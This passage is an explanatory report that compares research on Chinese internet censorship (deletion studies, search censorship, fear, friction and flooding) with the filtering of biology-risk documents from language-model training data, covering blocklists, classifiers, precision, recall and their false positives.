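# What selective removal achieves: lessons from Chinese internet censorship for filtering AI training data

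## Background: how China censors the internet and how training data is filtered

The Chinese government and the companies it regulates censor the internet together. They block foreign websites, delete posts, steer search results and publish large amounts of their own material. Training-data filtering is a newer and much smaller practice. Before training a language model, a developer removes some of the documents the model would otherwise learn from, usually because they contain knowledge that could help someone do harm. Both practices remove part of an enormous body of text and leave most of it in place. Political scientists have studied for years how censorship affects Chinese readers, and their results give some idea of what to expect from filtering, as long as one accounts for the differences between human readers and models.

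### The layers of Chinese censorship

The outermost layer is the Great Firewall, the equipment that inspects internet traffic at China's borders. One of its methods is to interfere when a browser asks a server to translate a site's name into a numerical address. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) explains that devices at or near the border compare the names in these requests with a list of patterns and send back a false answer when a name matches. Researchers documented this method as early as 2002. The monitoring project GreatFire, in *Trends & statistics*, counts 130,831 blocked addresses, or 29 per cent of those for which it has a clear result. That share covers only addresses GreatFire tests and can't be applied to the web as a whole. In 2026, pages that weren't blocked reached mainland China at about a tenth of the speed GreatFire measured at its comparison point, though ordinary network congestion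 may account for some of the difference.

With some money and patience, a user can get around the Firewall using a virtual private network (VPN), a service that encrypts traffic and sends it through a computer abroad.

Inside the Firewall, the government leaves most of the removal to companies. *Missing Links* (2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a system of liability in which officials expect platforms to keep users' posts within the law and within unwritten political guidelines, and can fine platforms or revoke their licences if they fail. The penalties increased under an amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). According to Jiang (*AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*, 2025), a company that does not stop or remove banned content now faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000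 to $70,000), or up to 10 million yuan where the consequences are "particularly severe".

Companies must remove a broad and partly vague range of content. The 2019 rules for short videos, which Citizen Lab reproduces, list 21 kinds of forbidden content, including attacks on the political system and anything that promotes "a negative and decadent outlook on life". Because companies are penalised for what they miss and have to guess what the rules cover, they have good reason to err on the side of deleting. In a single clean-up campaign in early 2025, platforms removed more than a million items, according to *China*, Freedom House's 2025 report on internet freedom in the country.

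Chinese search platforms also censor results. Citizen Lab tested eight of them and found over 60,000 censorship rules. A companion piece to the study, *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023), distinguishes "hard" censorship, where a query returns nothing, from "soft" censorship, where it returns results only from approved sources. On web search engines, these are generally government sites and state-aligned media. Many rules are plain lists of words, and some require a combination, such as one that applies only when a query contains both "Be the next Ukraine" and "Taiwan".

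Search engine censorship makes up for two weaknesses of the Firewall. Because most sites now encrypt their traffic, the Firewall can usually only block a whole site or leave it alone, and blocking a site causes a connection error that the user may notice. A search engine can hide one topic while leaving the rest of a site in its results, and the user sees no error. The number of rules a search engine has is a poor measure of how much it removes. Citizen Lab found that Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, had more rules than Microsoft's Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results.

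The Chinese government also publishes material of its own. In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), the political scientist Margaret Roberts estimated that government workers write about 448 million social media posts a year under false names. The estimate comes from her work with Gary King and Jennifer Pan. Their paper, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), finds that the posts are meant to distract readers rather than argue with them. The government also uses newspapers to spread state-coordinated media, which is news that a government scripts or selects and that many outlets then publish. *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of a study of Chinese newspapers by Stanford's China centre (SCCEI), reports that such scripts made up 6.1 per cent of the articles in Communist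 Party papers in 2012 and 7.8 per cent in 2022, and more than half on some politically sensitive days.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts sorts these methods into fear, friction, and flooding, according to how they affect people. She first set out these categories in her doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014).

Fear is censorship that threatens punishment for spreading or seeking information. Freedom House reports that in August 2024 the authorities cut off the journalist Gao Yu's home and mobile internet in retaliation for her online commentary. A colleague who drops a story after hearing about this is responding to fear. Roberts finds that the government uses fear mainly against people with an audience, such as journalists, activists and academics, and seldom against ordinary users. By her definition, the fines in the Cybersecurity Law are also fear, aimed at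 companies.

Friction is censorship that makes information take more time, money or effort to get, without making it unavailable. The Firewall is the standard example. Another is the slowing of Google's services, which the government began after Google stopped censoring its search results. When Roberts did fieldwork in China in the summer of 2010, she found that most of the young Gmail users she interviewed had moved to Chinese providers. Nobody had forbidden them to use Gmail, and many did not know that the government was causing the delays.

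Roberts also counts the deletion of posts as friction. Her scheme concerns access to information, and other accounts of the same event usually survive somewhere but take longer to find. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Henry Farrell, she puts the rearranging of search results in the same category. In this report, "targeted deletion" means the removal of chosen items after they appear. A single deletion can involve two of Roberts's categories, because the threat of a fine leads the company to remove the post, and its absence then slows down the reader.

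Flooding means publishing large amounts of material to distract from, dilute or outweigh other information. Roberts's dissertation cites government training documents that present as a model a local campaign for a controversial chemical plant. Officials found studies that played down the environmental damage, gave them to as many newspapers as they could, and hired sympathetic experts to post in online forums. The critics' view was still available, but a resident who looked up the plant would have had to read past all this material to find it.

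Anyone determined enough can get past both friction and flooding. In *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that this suits the government, since small obstacles turn most people away and the few who persist are easier to watch. A scheme's porosity is how much of the removed material people can still reach, and how hard it is to do so. Porosity also lets censors be selective. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that Chinese censors were more concerned with a post's collective-action potential, its capacity to help people organise or act together, than with whether it criticised the state.

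### From web page to chatbot

Suppose a university publishes a page that explains how laboratories weaken a virus to make a vaccine. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, saves the page along with billions of others. A quality filter then removes spam, garbled text and duplicates. The filter keeps the vaccine page because it is well written. The remaining text is the raw training corpus, from which a language model learns.

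The next step is the training-data filter, which removes documents because of their subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one in *Deep Ignorance* to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. That biology is the target domain, the knowledge the filter should keep out. Everything the model should still learn, including ordinary biology, is the retained domain. The filter first checks each document against a blocklist, a list of terms that another language model drew up from about 24,000 specialised papers. Documents containing two or more of the terms go on to a second check. The rest, about 92 per cent, stay in the corpus without further review. The vaccine page, which has "pathogen" in its first paragraph, probably goes on to the second check.

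The second check is a classifier, a small model that reads a document and scores what it is about. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It is needed because a recipe for a dangerous virus and a history of vaccination share much of their vocabulary, so words alone can mislead. If the score exceeds a threshold, the document is removed. The two-stage design needs little computation, because looking up words takes almost none and the classifier reads only the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running it took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model itself.

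If the vaccine page survives filtering, it becomes part of the text used in pretraining. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model is trained to predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to reduce its errors. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in a final phase with a larger share of instructive and specialised documents. After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant, so developers usually add post-training, which shapes how it answers. Post-training also teaches refusal, which means declining certain requests. Refusal leaves the model's underlying knowledge largely intact, which is one reason to filter the data before pretraining. Anyone who has the weights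 can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, whether to make it better at law or to undo what the developer did.

Finally, the developer releases the model, often with a web search tool. The university's page is still online, so a model that never saw it in training can fetch and read it during a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material when someone gave it to them.

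### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can remove items it should keep and miss items it should remove. Precision is the share of removed items that the filter was right to remove. Recall is the share of items it should remove that it does remove.

For example, a corpus might contain ten documents, four of them harmful. A blocklist that flags documents with at least two listed terms might flag five: three of the harmful ones, the vaccine page and a history of an epidemic. It misses the fourth harmful document, which uses everyday language and contains only one listed term. The developer can remove all five flagged documents or have a classifier review them. The classifier might clear the two harmless documents and, by mistake, one of the harmful ones. The developer could instead tighten the blocklist to flag any document with a single listed term, which would catch all four harmful documents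 but also four harmless ones.

| Scheme | Removed | Harmful among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, two terms | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| Blocklist, two terms, then classifier | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Blocklist, one term | 8 | 4 | 50% | 100% |

None of the three is best on every measure. Adding the classifier raises precision here but cannot raise recall, because it only checks documents the blocklist has flagged. O'Brien and colleagues leaned towards removing too much. In the final phase of training, their blocklist alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96 per cent, so the classifier restored nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. Chinese platforms that delete broadly for fear of fines make the same trade-off, accepting lower precision for higher recall.

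Both measures require knowing which documents were meant to be removed. O'Brien and colleagues had experts label examples of the biology they wanted out, while outsiders who study Chinese censorship have to infer the censors' intentions from what disappears. Both measures also count documents rather than knowledge. A filter with a recall of 75 per cent misses one target document in four, and that document might repeat everything in the three it removed.

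### A reader who chooses and a reader who does not

Roberts's account of friction depends on internet users being what *Censored* calls "rationally ignorant." They have far more to read than they have time for, so they make an effort only where they expect it to be worthwhile, and they leave a slow page for a faster one.

A model in pretraining doesn't choose what to read. It is trained on whatever text the developer supplies, and a document from an obscure forum takes no more effort than a newspaper's front page. Once a crawler has the text, slowing the page down or moving it to the tenth screen of search results has no effect. The nearest equivalent to a prominent position is showing the model some sources more often than others. Deleting a page makes information harder for a person to find, but the error page may make them curious. If a developer removes every copy and paraphrase from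 the corpus, the model can't learn the information from it and gets no sign that anything was removed. A censor can tolerate a banned essay on a foreign server because most people will never look for it, but if a filter misses the essay, the model will be trained on it.

Friction describes the effect of filtering fairly well after training, when impatient people are involved again. Someone who wants the missing knowledge from a filtered model has to fine-tune it, paste in the text or let it search, and each of these takes some time, money and skill.

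### Four questions for a removal scheme

Anyone who designs or assesses a removal scheme, for a platform or a corpus, needs to answer four questions. The first is what the scheme targets in practice, which may differ from its makers' stated rule. The second is how much gets through, which starts with recall for a filter and with the number of people who bypass it for the Firewall. The third is what it takes to reach what was blocked or removed, whether VPN fees and slow pages or fine-tuning runs, and who has the means to do it. The fourth is what the remover loses. Every scheme with imperfect precision removes useful material along with the harmful, and the vaccine page is a small example of what a model's owner can lose to a biology filter.

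## Finding out what Chinese censors target: criticism or collective action

Some of the Chinese government's instructions to censors leak, but nobody outside knows how typical the leaked ones are. Researchers therefore rely mostly on deletions, and a single deletion proves little because it tends to fit several rules. For example, a censor might delete a furious post about police beating villagers at a protest because it criticises the state or because it spreads news of the protest.

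In 2013 King and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. Most earlier writers had assumed that censors remove posts that criticize the state, its policies or its leaders. King and colleagues proposed instead that censors remove posts about events with collective-action potential, whether the posts attack the government, praise it or never mention it. Both theories predict that censors will remove the furious post, but they differ on other posts. If censors target only collective action, they should leave up harsh criticism unrelated to any protest and remove praise for the government posted about a protest. If they target only criticism, they should do the reverse.

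### Catching posts before they disappear

Researchers can study deleted posts only if they have copies made before the deletion. King and colleagues wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, soon after users published them, and then repeatedly checked whether each post was still online. Because censors read posts mostly by hand, the software could copy posts before censors removed them, but it had to work quickly, since the vast majority of deletions came within 24 hours. Removals were easy to distinguish from server failures because sites replaced deleted posts with a notice.

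The researchers picked 85 topics and used keywords to collect posts on each. They ranked the topics beforehand by how politically sensitive they seemed, with dissidents near the top, the one-child policy in the middle and a video game near the bottom. Over six months they collected 3,674,698 posts, then drew 127,283 at random for closer analysis.

Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall, but a topic's sensitivity ranking only weakly predicted how many of its posts they removed. They removed 24 per cent of posts on the most sensitive topics, 17 per cent in the middle group and 16 per cent in the lowest. If censors simply worked from a list of forbidden subjects, these rates should have differed much more.

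Timing explained more. Online discussion of any topic is mostly quiet, with occasional bursts after an event. King and colleagues looked for days when the number of posts on a topic rose far above its usual level (roughly three standard deviations) and found 87 bursts in 67 of the topics. They traced each burst to an event and sorted the events into five types: collective action, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. An event counted as collective action if it involved an offline protest or crowd, concerned someone who had organised one before, or touched on a nationalist cause that had already led to street protests. Two people applied these rules separately and agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

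The measure they used, censorship magnitude, is a subtraction:

percentage of posts deleted during the burst − percentage deleted on the same topic outside bursts

A topic that loses 5 per cent of its posts on ordinary days and 32 per cent during a burst scores 27, which was the average for collective-action events. Policy events averaged −1 and other news −4, so a surge of discussion about a new policy brought no extra deletion on average.

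Some of the highest-scoring events had little to do with opposition to the state. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that iodised salt protects against radiation, and people rushed to buy it. Censors deleted posts about the salt heavily, and more so on local websites than on national ones. On a local site in Wenzhou, they also removed posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner with a record of organising people, even though the central government backed Chen.

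Censors deleted pornography and criticism of the censors at a high rate whether or not there was a burst of posts. The theory of collective action does not explain this, and King and colleagues treat these as separate targets.

### One burst: the arrest of Ai Weiwei

On 3 April 2011 the Chinese authorities arrested the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei. Posts about him jumped, and so did deletions. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, an account of a talk by King, reports that censors deleted 50 per cent or more of the posts in bursts like this one. Posts about the one-child policy also jumped in the same months, when people speculated that the government might reverse it. Many of those posts opposed the policy, but the deletion rate did not change.

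That comparison can't rule out the older theory by itself, since the posts about Ai may simply have been angrier. King and colleagues therefore compared posts about the same event that took opposite sides. They had people read a small sample of posts, label them as critical of the state, supportive or neither, and then used a statistical method to estimate the share of each label in the rest. This gives the share of deleted posts that are critical. What they wanted was the reverse, the share of critical posts that censors delete, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

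P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) ÷ P(critical)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a burst contains 200 posts, 60 per cent of them critical, and that censors delete 160 posts, of which 60 per cent are also critical. The formula gives a deletion rate for critical posts of 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 80 per cent, the same as for the other posts in the burst. Most of the deleted posts are critical only because most of the burst is, so their share of the deletions doesn't show that censors are targeting criticism.

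The real estimates were similar. King and colleagues examined Ai's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in the city of Fuzhou by a man whose home the authorities had demolished. Censors removed about 80 per cent of posts about these events, and they removed critical posts no more often than supportive ones. They removed about 10 per cent of posts about the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, again regardless of whether the posts were critical or supportive. They left up a post that called the government of Yulin, in Shaanxi province, "a government without humanity" and accused all its officials of keeping mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the state's efforts to compensate people who lose their homes.

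The censors delete even posts that support the government, which seems odd. King and colleagues think they remove every post about certain events because it is easier to judge what a post is about than whether it could stir people up, which readers would rarely agree on. This rule has poor precision for catching calls to protest, but thousands of employees at different companies can apply it consistently within a day.

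Ai's arrest counts as a collective-action event whether or not a crowd formed, because the definition includes events involving anyone with a history of organising. Censors might have deleted posts about the arrest because Ai could mobilise people, because the discussion embarrassed the Party, or because of who he was. Comparing critics with supporters doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and much of the later dispute is about them.

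### Writing the posts instead of collecting them

The 2013 study covered only posts that had appeared online. Many Chinese sites hold some submissions for review before publishing them. If that review had stopped the harshest criticism, the researchers would have seen only milder posts and overestimated how much criticism the censors tolerated. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, avoided this problem by writing and submitting posts themselves.

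The researchers opened two accounts at each of 100 sites, including three large microblogging services similar to Twitter. In three rounds between April and July 2013, they picked events that people were already discussing, some involving protest and others only a policy or an official. For each event, native speakers wrote posts for and against the government, modelled on real posts that included ones censors had deleted. All 1,200 posts were unique. The versions the researchers compared had the same keywords, came from the same group of writers and were similar in length.

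Each account submitted two posts. One account might defend the government over a protest and criticize it over a tax, while another did the opposite. The pairing, the order of the posts and the events they covered were randomly assigned to each account, so differences between sites or writers could not cause a systematic difference in deletion between types of post.

Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Taking the government's side made almost no difference. Across twelve events, the estimated chance of censorship was slightly higher for posts supporting the government in six and slightly lower in the other six, and all but one of the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

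King and colleagues also set up their own social media site in China, closed to everyone else, to see how the censorship tools worked. They rented a server, installed a widely used forum package and asked the supplier's support staff how to satisfy the authorities. By default, the software reviewed nothing. The site's manager could turn on review by keyword, user, internet address or time of day, and could delete posts in bulk. The support staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, from which the team estimated that Chinese companies employ 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

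Automatic review was common in the experiment too, with 66 of the 100 sites holding back at least some submissions. The sites used keywords to select posts for review, and human readers then decided which to publish. The sites held 40 per cent of all the team's posts, and 63 per cent of those never appeared, about a quarter of everything submitted. Yet review explained almost none of the difference between protest posts and others. The researchers estimated its contribution at 0.3 of a percentage point, with a confidence interval that included zero.

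The keywords worked poorly. Sites held slightly more posts for review that favoured the government than posts that opposed it, apparently because praise for an anti-corruption policy uses the word "corruption" a lot. Government-run sites relied on review most. King and colleagues suggest that this is because employees at those sites could lose their jobs over one missed post, whereas private sites want to publish as much as they can to attract users. Anyone who had only the keyword list would have misjudged what the whole system removes. This probably explains why earlier researchers, working from different sites' lists, could not agree.

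The team also tested cases just outside the theory. A protest that took place only online and a march in Hong Kong produced no clear increase in deletion. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping visited a Beijing steamed-bun shop, which set off a burst of 82,280 posts, some harshly critical. Censors removed 18 per cent of the critical posts and 14 per cent of the supportive ones, a difference well within the margin of error. When a burst of posts about artists and their cats included Ai Weiwei, censors removed only 6 per cent, so his name was evidently not enough to trigger heavy deletion.

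### Criticism that officials asked for

Chinese ministries and provincial governments regularly publish draft policies online and invite comments. *Is Consultation the New Normal?* (2017) examined these consultations at more than a hundred such bodies. A citizen who criticizes a draft is doing what officials requested, so we should not expect censors to delete the comment.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that a significant portion of the posts in the 2013 sample coincided with campaigns of this kind. The original analysis put solicited and unsolicited criticism in one category, which could hide a difference in how censors treated them. Suppose, in a hypothetical sample, that 60 of 100 critical posts about policy were written during a consultation. If censors delete 5 per cent of those 60 and 20 per cent of the other 40, they delete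 11 of the 100. If they also delete 10 per cent of supportive posts, they would look indifferent to criticism, even though they delete unsolicited criticism at twice the rate of supportive posts. After reanalysing the aggregate data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky concluded that the evidence supports only "a more conservative version" of the original thesis.

Randomising the posts in 2014 does not answer this objection. The researchers still chose the policy events, and if officials wanted comments on one of those policies, they would have welcomed an invented complaint as readily as a real one. The bun-shop burst is better evidence against the objection, because nobody had invited the posts mocking Xi's lunch. The objection therefore weakens the claim that criticism makes no difference at all, but it cannot explain all the criticism that censors left alone.

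### Criticism of the Party and of its performance

Another objection is that "criticism" covers things a one-party state regards very differently. In *The Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao (2018) distinguishes complaints about performance, such as a badly handled flood, from political challenges, which question the Communist Party's right to rule. A blog post about a corrupt official can call for better supervision or blame infighting among Party factions. Shao argues that blaming infighting is far more threatening, because it contradicts the Party's image as a united body that serves everyone.

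Real events rarely vary in just one of these respects, so Shao used invented ones. About 60 Chinese media professionals rated the political sensitivity of short scenarios on a seven-point scale, with key terms changed between versions. Political challenges raised the ratings, but performance complaints did so only when the scenario also contained a strong political challenge. Collective-action potential also raised the ratings, so Shao's result adds to the earlier finding rather than replacing it.

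Shao also objects to the events in the 2014 experiment. Three of the four protests challenged Party rule as well as involving collective action, which makes it hard to say which feature the censors reacted to. Sorting the events by both features makes the difficulty visible:

| | Little challenge to Party rule | Strong challenge to Party rule |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, or a past organiser | Villagers in Panxu fighting over land for a golf course | A self-immolation over Tibet; a deadly clash in Xinjiang; an album by Ai Weiwei |
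| Neither | A rental tax; traffic fines; other policies | Arguably, the investigation of a Sichuan vice governor |

Most of the experiment compared the bottom left with the top right. But Panxu, a local land dispute that drew a crowd, is in the top left, and posts about it were still removed at least about 20 percentage points more often than posts about policies. There is much less evidence for the bottom right. Posts about the vice governor were removed no more often than others, which counts against Shao, though the Party had already opened the investigation and may not have minded people discussing it. King and colleagues also found uncensored posts from August 2013 that called for multiparty competition, but these don't show how many similar posts were removed.

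Shao's evidence also has a weakness, because it comes from sixty journalists and editors judging hypothetical stories rather than from a record of deletions. It shows how professionals expect the rules to work in news outlets, where editors are probably more cautious than bloggers. Still, it fills the part of the table for which there were few real events.

### Who is writing, and who is deleting

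Some researchers doubt that the content of a post matters most. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) used leaked documents from a social media company to study which users the company reported to the government. Content mattered less than commonly thought, and influence mattered more. The authorities could tolerate open debate but wanted to manage anyone outside the Party who was gaining a following. Being reported is different from having a post deleted, and may be worse, so this is evidence about Roberts's "fear" more than about deletion. Still, it fits the case of Ai Weiwei. It also reveals a gap in the 2014 experiment, which used new accounts with no following and so could not have detected a rule aimed at famous ones.

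The companies also have their own aims. Using leaked documents from Sina Weibo, the largest microblog, *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) found that the company disobeyed 16 per cent of government directives. Sina Weibo worried about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. A post may therefore survive because the state tolerates it or because a company ignored an order to remove it, which makes it harder to infer the government's intentions from what remains online.

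*Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo* (2019) sorted posts into 14 categories, such as protest and rainstorm, and found that sentiment was the only indicator of deletion that held across them. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) cites this as a sign that the censors follow a subtler rule than a list of topics. The result may conflict less with King and colleagues' findings than it appears to. A category such as "protest" contains many events, and the most negative posts in it may be about the events most likely to lead to collective action. Negative posts also don't always criticize the state, since someone mourning the victims of an accident may blame nobody.

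### Deletion under Xi Jinping

The posts in the 2013 study date from before Xi became Party leader in November 2012, and the experiment took place within a year of his becoming leader. Several later accounts describe a harsher system. *Managing Digital Contention in China* finds that the space for venting dissent online has grown narrower under Xi. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, May 2026), a review of research on authoritarian states, reports that studies since 2013 have found censors removing posts that challenge the Party's primacy even when those posts do nothing to organize collective action. It also describes research on criminal judgments that were selectively removed from China's public database of court cases, which made the legal system look better.

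The range of censored subjects also seems to have broadened. ChinaFile's *Weibo Whack-a-Mole* ranked the most-censored Weibo events of 2017 by how widely people shared posts before they disappeared. The top ten included an arson attack by a nanny, sexual abuse at a kindergarten, the state broadcaster's New Year gala and the sacking of a table tennis coach. Few of these sound like protests. But the ranking favours popular posts and has no comparison group of posts that survived, and public anger over a kindergarten can bring a crowd to its gates. The ranking shows that censors removed many posts about scandals, but not why. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises an argument by the political scientist Zirui Yang that deleting politically harmless material serves to make censorship seem normal, because people get used to seeing it everywhere.

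Weibo now also displays users' locations, which its operators present as a way to curb bad behaviour. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) finds that the measure did not deter criticism from users abroad. Deletion has never been complete, even for posts about collective action, the best-documented target. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) analysed 13.2 billion microblog posts from 2009 to 2017 and found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities, despite censorship.

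Automation could change the target again. Talgatova lists algorithmic moderation among the developments that research has to keep pace with. In 2011 censors had good reason to judge whole events, because human readers could not agree about single posts and keyword software judged them even less well. A language model can read every post and follow a finer instruction, such as deleting calls to gather but keeping complaints. It could also delete every complaint with little extra work. A rule that researchers inferred from the decisions of human censors in 2011 may not describe what such a system removes.

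### What survives, and why a ruler might leave criticism up

The best-supported part of the original finding is that collective-action potential raises the chance of deletion whichever side a post takes. This pattern appears in the collected posts, the experiment (including the Panxu case) and Shao's survey. There is also strong evidence that censors in the early 2010s left a great deal of harsh criticism online. But the claim that criticism has no effect on deletion has not held up. Criticism of the Party's right to rule seems to raise the chance of deletion on its own, and uninvited criticism may raise it more than the 2013 figures suggest. Censors have probably become less tolerant of both since then.

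King and colleagues argue that the Chinese government leaves some criticism online because complaints are useful to the leadership. Officials in Beijing cannot easily learn from a mayor's own reports that he is corrupt or incompetent, but they can learn it from angry residents. The leadership can then replace the mayor, which removes a cause of unrest and makes the system look responsive. On this view, reading complaints does more to prevent protest than deleting them would. Shao adds that covering up a failure invites more criticism, since it suggests the government can do nothing else about the problem.

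The argument also explains why officials actively collect complaints through consultations, and why political challenges are treated more harshly. The leadership can act on a complaint about a polluted river, but meeting a demand for multiparty elections would mean giving up power.

The idea that China's leadership tolerates complaints because it values the information in them is still an interpretation, since deletion records show what stayed online but not why. The companies Miller studied were competing with Tencent and would have left some criticism up for purely commercial reasons. If the leadership values complaints as information, it should tolerate them even on sites with no competitors, and should sometimes act on them. If the tolerance is commercial, complaints should disappear wherever companies stop competing for users.

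### Changing one feature at a time

Better comparisons have advanced this dispute more than bigger samples have. The 2013 study compared critics and supporters of the state within the same event. The experiment also kept keywords and writers the same, and Shao changed a few words in an invented story. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) compared deleted and surviving Weibo posts that contained the same sensitive keywords, after separating posts that censors had removed from those their authors had withdrawn. Its classifier predicted censorship significantly better than non-expert humans did, but accurate prediction doesn't show what censors target. If posts about protests also tend to be angry, a classifier can predict deletion from anger alone, whether censors are looking for anger or for protest.

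A direct test uses pairs of items that are alike except for one feature. To test for collective action, one might write 100 pairs of posts about village land disputes. In one version the villagers send a letter to the town hall, and in the other they gather outside it. Tone, length, place names and blame stay the same. Suppose the censors keep both versions in 70 pairs, remove both in 5, remove only the gathering in 22, and remove only the letter in 3. Only the 25 pairs with different outcomes give evidence of an effect, which is estimated at (22 − 3) ÷ 100, or 19 percentage points. A second set of pairs could test Shao's distinction directly by keeping the letter and changing only whether it blames the village head or the Party's monopoly on power.

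Someone assessing a training-data filter can run the same test much more easily, because they can test as many pairs as they write and don't need to pose as a user. For the biology filter, they could write a second version of the page on weakening a virus for a vaccine, keeping the technical vocabulary but replacing the laboratory steps with the history of who developed them. If the filter removes both versions, it is responding to the vocabulary or the subject, and if it removes only the original, it is responding to the instructions.

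## Drawing the boundary of a training-data filter

Targeted deletion from a training corpus requires a developer to decide which of several hundred million documents to exclude. Nobody can read that many, so the developer needs a sign of harmful content that software can detect with little computation. The developer also has to decide how strong the sign must be, and whether to remove the whole document or only a few words. Each choice either removes useful text or leaves harmful text in.

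### What a plain word list removes

The easiest sign of unwanted text to check for is a forbidden word. C4, a collection of English web pages from an April 2019 crawl, excludes every document that contains even one word from a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people, because it matched words regardless of how people used them. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied the same list to a newer crawl, where it removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3 per cent of those that mentioned Western men.

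The percentage of documents a filter removes can greatly understate how much text a developer loses. C4's word list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6 per cent, but from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21 per cent. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving ones about 430. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word, so the filter removes them more often, whatever they are about.

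### A word list backed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues also start their biology filter from a word list, but they built the list for one subject. They took 15,231 of their specialised papers, keeping the others for testing, and had a language model pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in general text and check that each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they compared the specialised papers with ordinary biology papers and kept only terms that occurred in the specialised ones at least 40 per cent of the time. This left 6,178 terms.

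Some of these, such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), are fairly specific to the target domain. Others, such as "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "microcephaly", are common throughout biology and medicine. A filter that requires two terms before flagging a document wrongly flags fewer documents because of such words. It probably doesn't eliminate the bias against long documents, since the terms can be anywhere in the text.

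In tests on labelled documents, the list had about 98 per cent recall. Its precision was 58 per cent on one test set and 44 per cent on another that included ordinary web pages. Even the lower figure is probably too high for the whole web, because more than a third of the documents in the test set belonged to the target domain. The list flagged 8.42 per cent of the web documents in the main phase of training. For 44 per cent of those to be real targets, 3.7 per cent of all web documents would have to be about dangerous biology. If the true share were 0.1 per cent, at most one flagged document in 84 would be a target. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data because labelling enough of it was too hard, and they accept that their filters probably remove a lot of harmless text.

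The classifier is meant to restore some of that text. Dangerous knowledge on the web does not always appear in journal articles, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news articles, and trained the classifier on these too. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged and a larger model had then labelled. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

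O'Brien and colleagues set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the classifier needed only a slight suspicion. They also trained a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5. The final phase of training drew on about 89 million documents, which gives these results:

| Filter, final phase | Share removed | Documents removed | Share of flagged documents given back |
|---|---|---|---|
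| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million | none |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million | 47% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million | 78% |

The last column is the difference between the two removal rates divided by the first rate. For the stricter threshold, this is (9.36 − 4.96) ÷ 9.36 = 0.47, or about 3.9 million documents. In the main phase, the looser threshold had a larger effect, cutting removals from 8.42 to 0.94 per cent of documents.

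The documents that the stricter classifier returned to the training data seem to have contained little of the target knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.0 per cent. A model whose data was filtered with the list alone scored 35.4 per cent, and one whose data was filtered with both list and classifier throughout training scored 35.3 per cent. When the researchers had the models rate each answer separately, without comparing the options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent and the two filtered models scored 24.4 and 25.7 per cent, close to guessing.

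Even so, the two-stage filter made some odd mistakes. It removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues read a few removed documents from each source. Most were scientific papers, as intended, but articles on the social and economic effects of the pandemic were common false positives, and most of the removals from a programming question-and-answer site looked like mistakes.

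### The price of a second look

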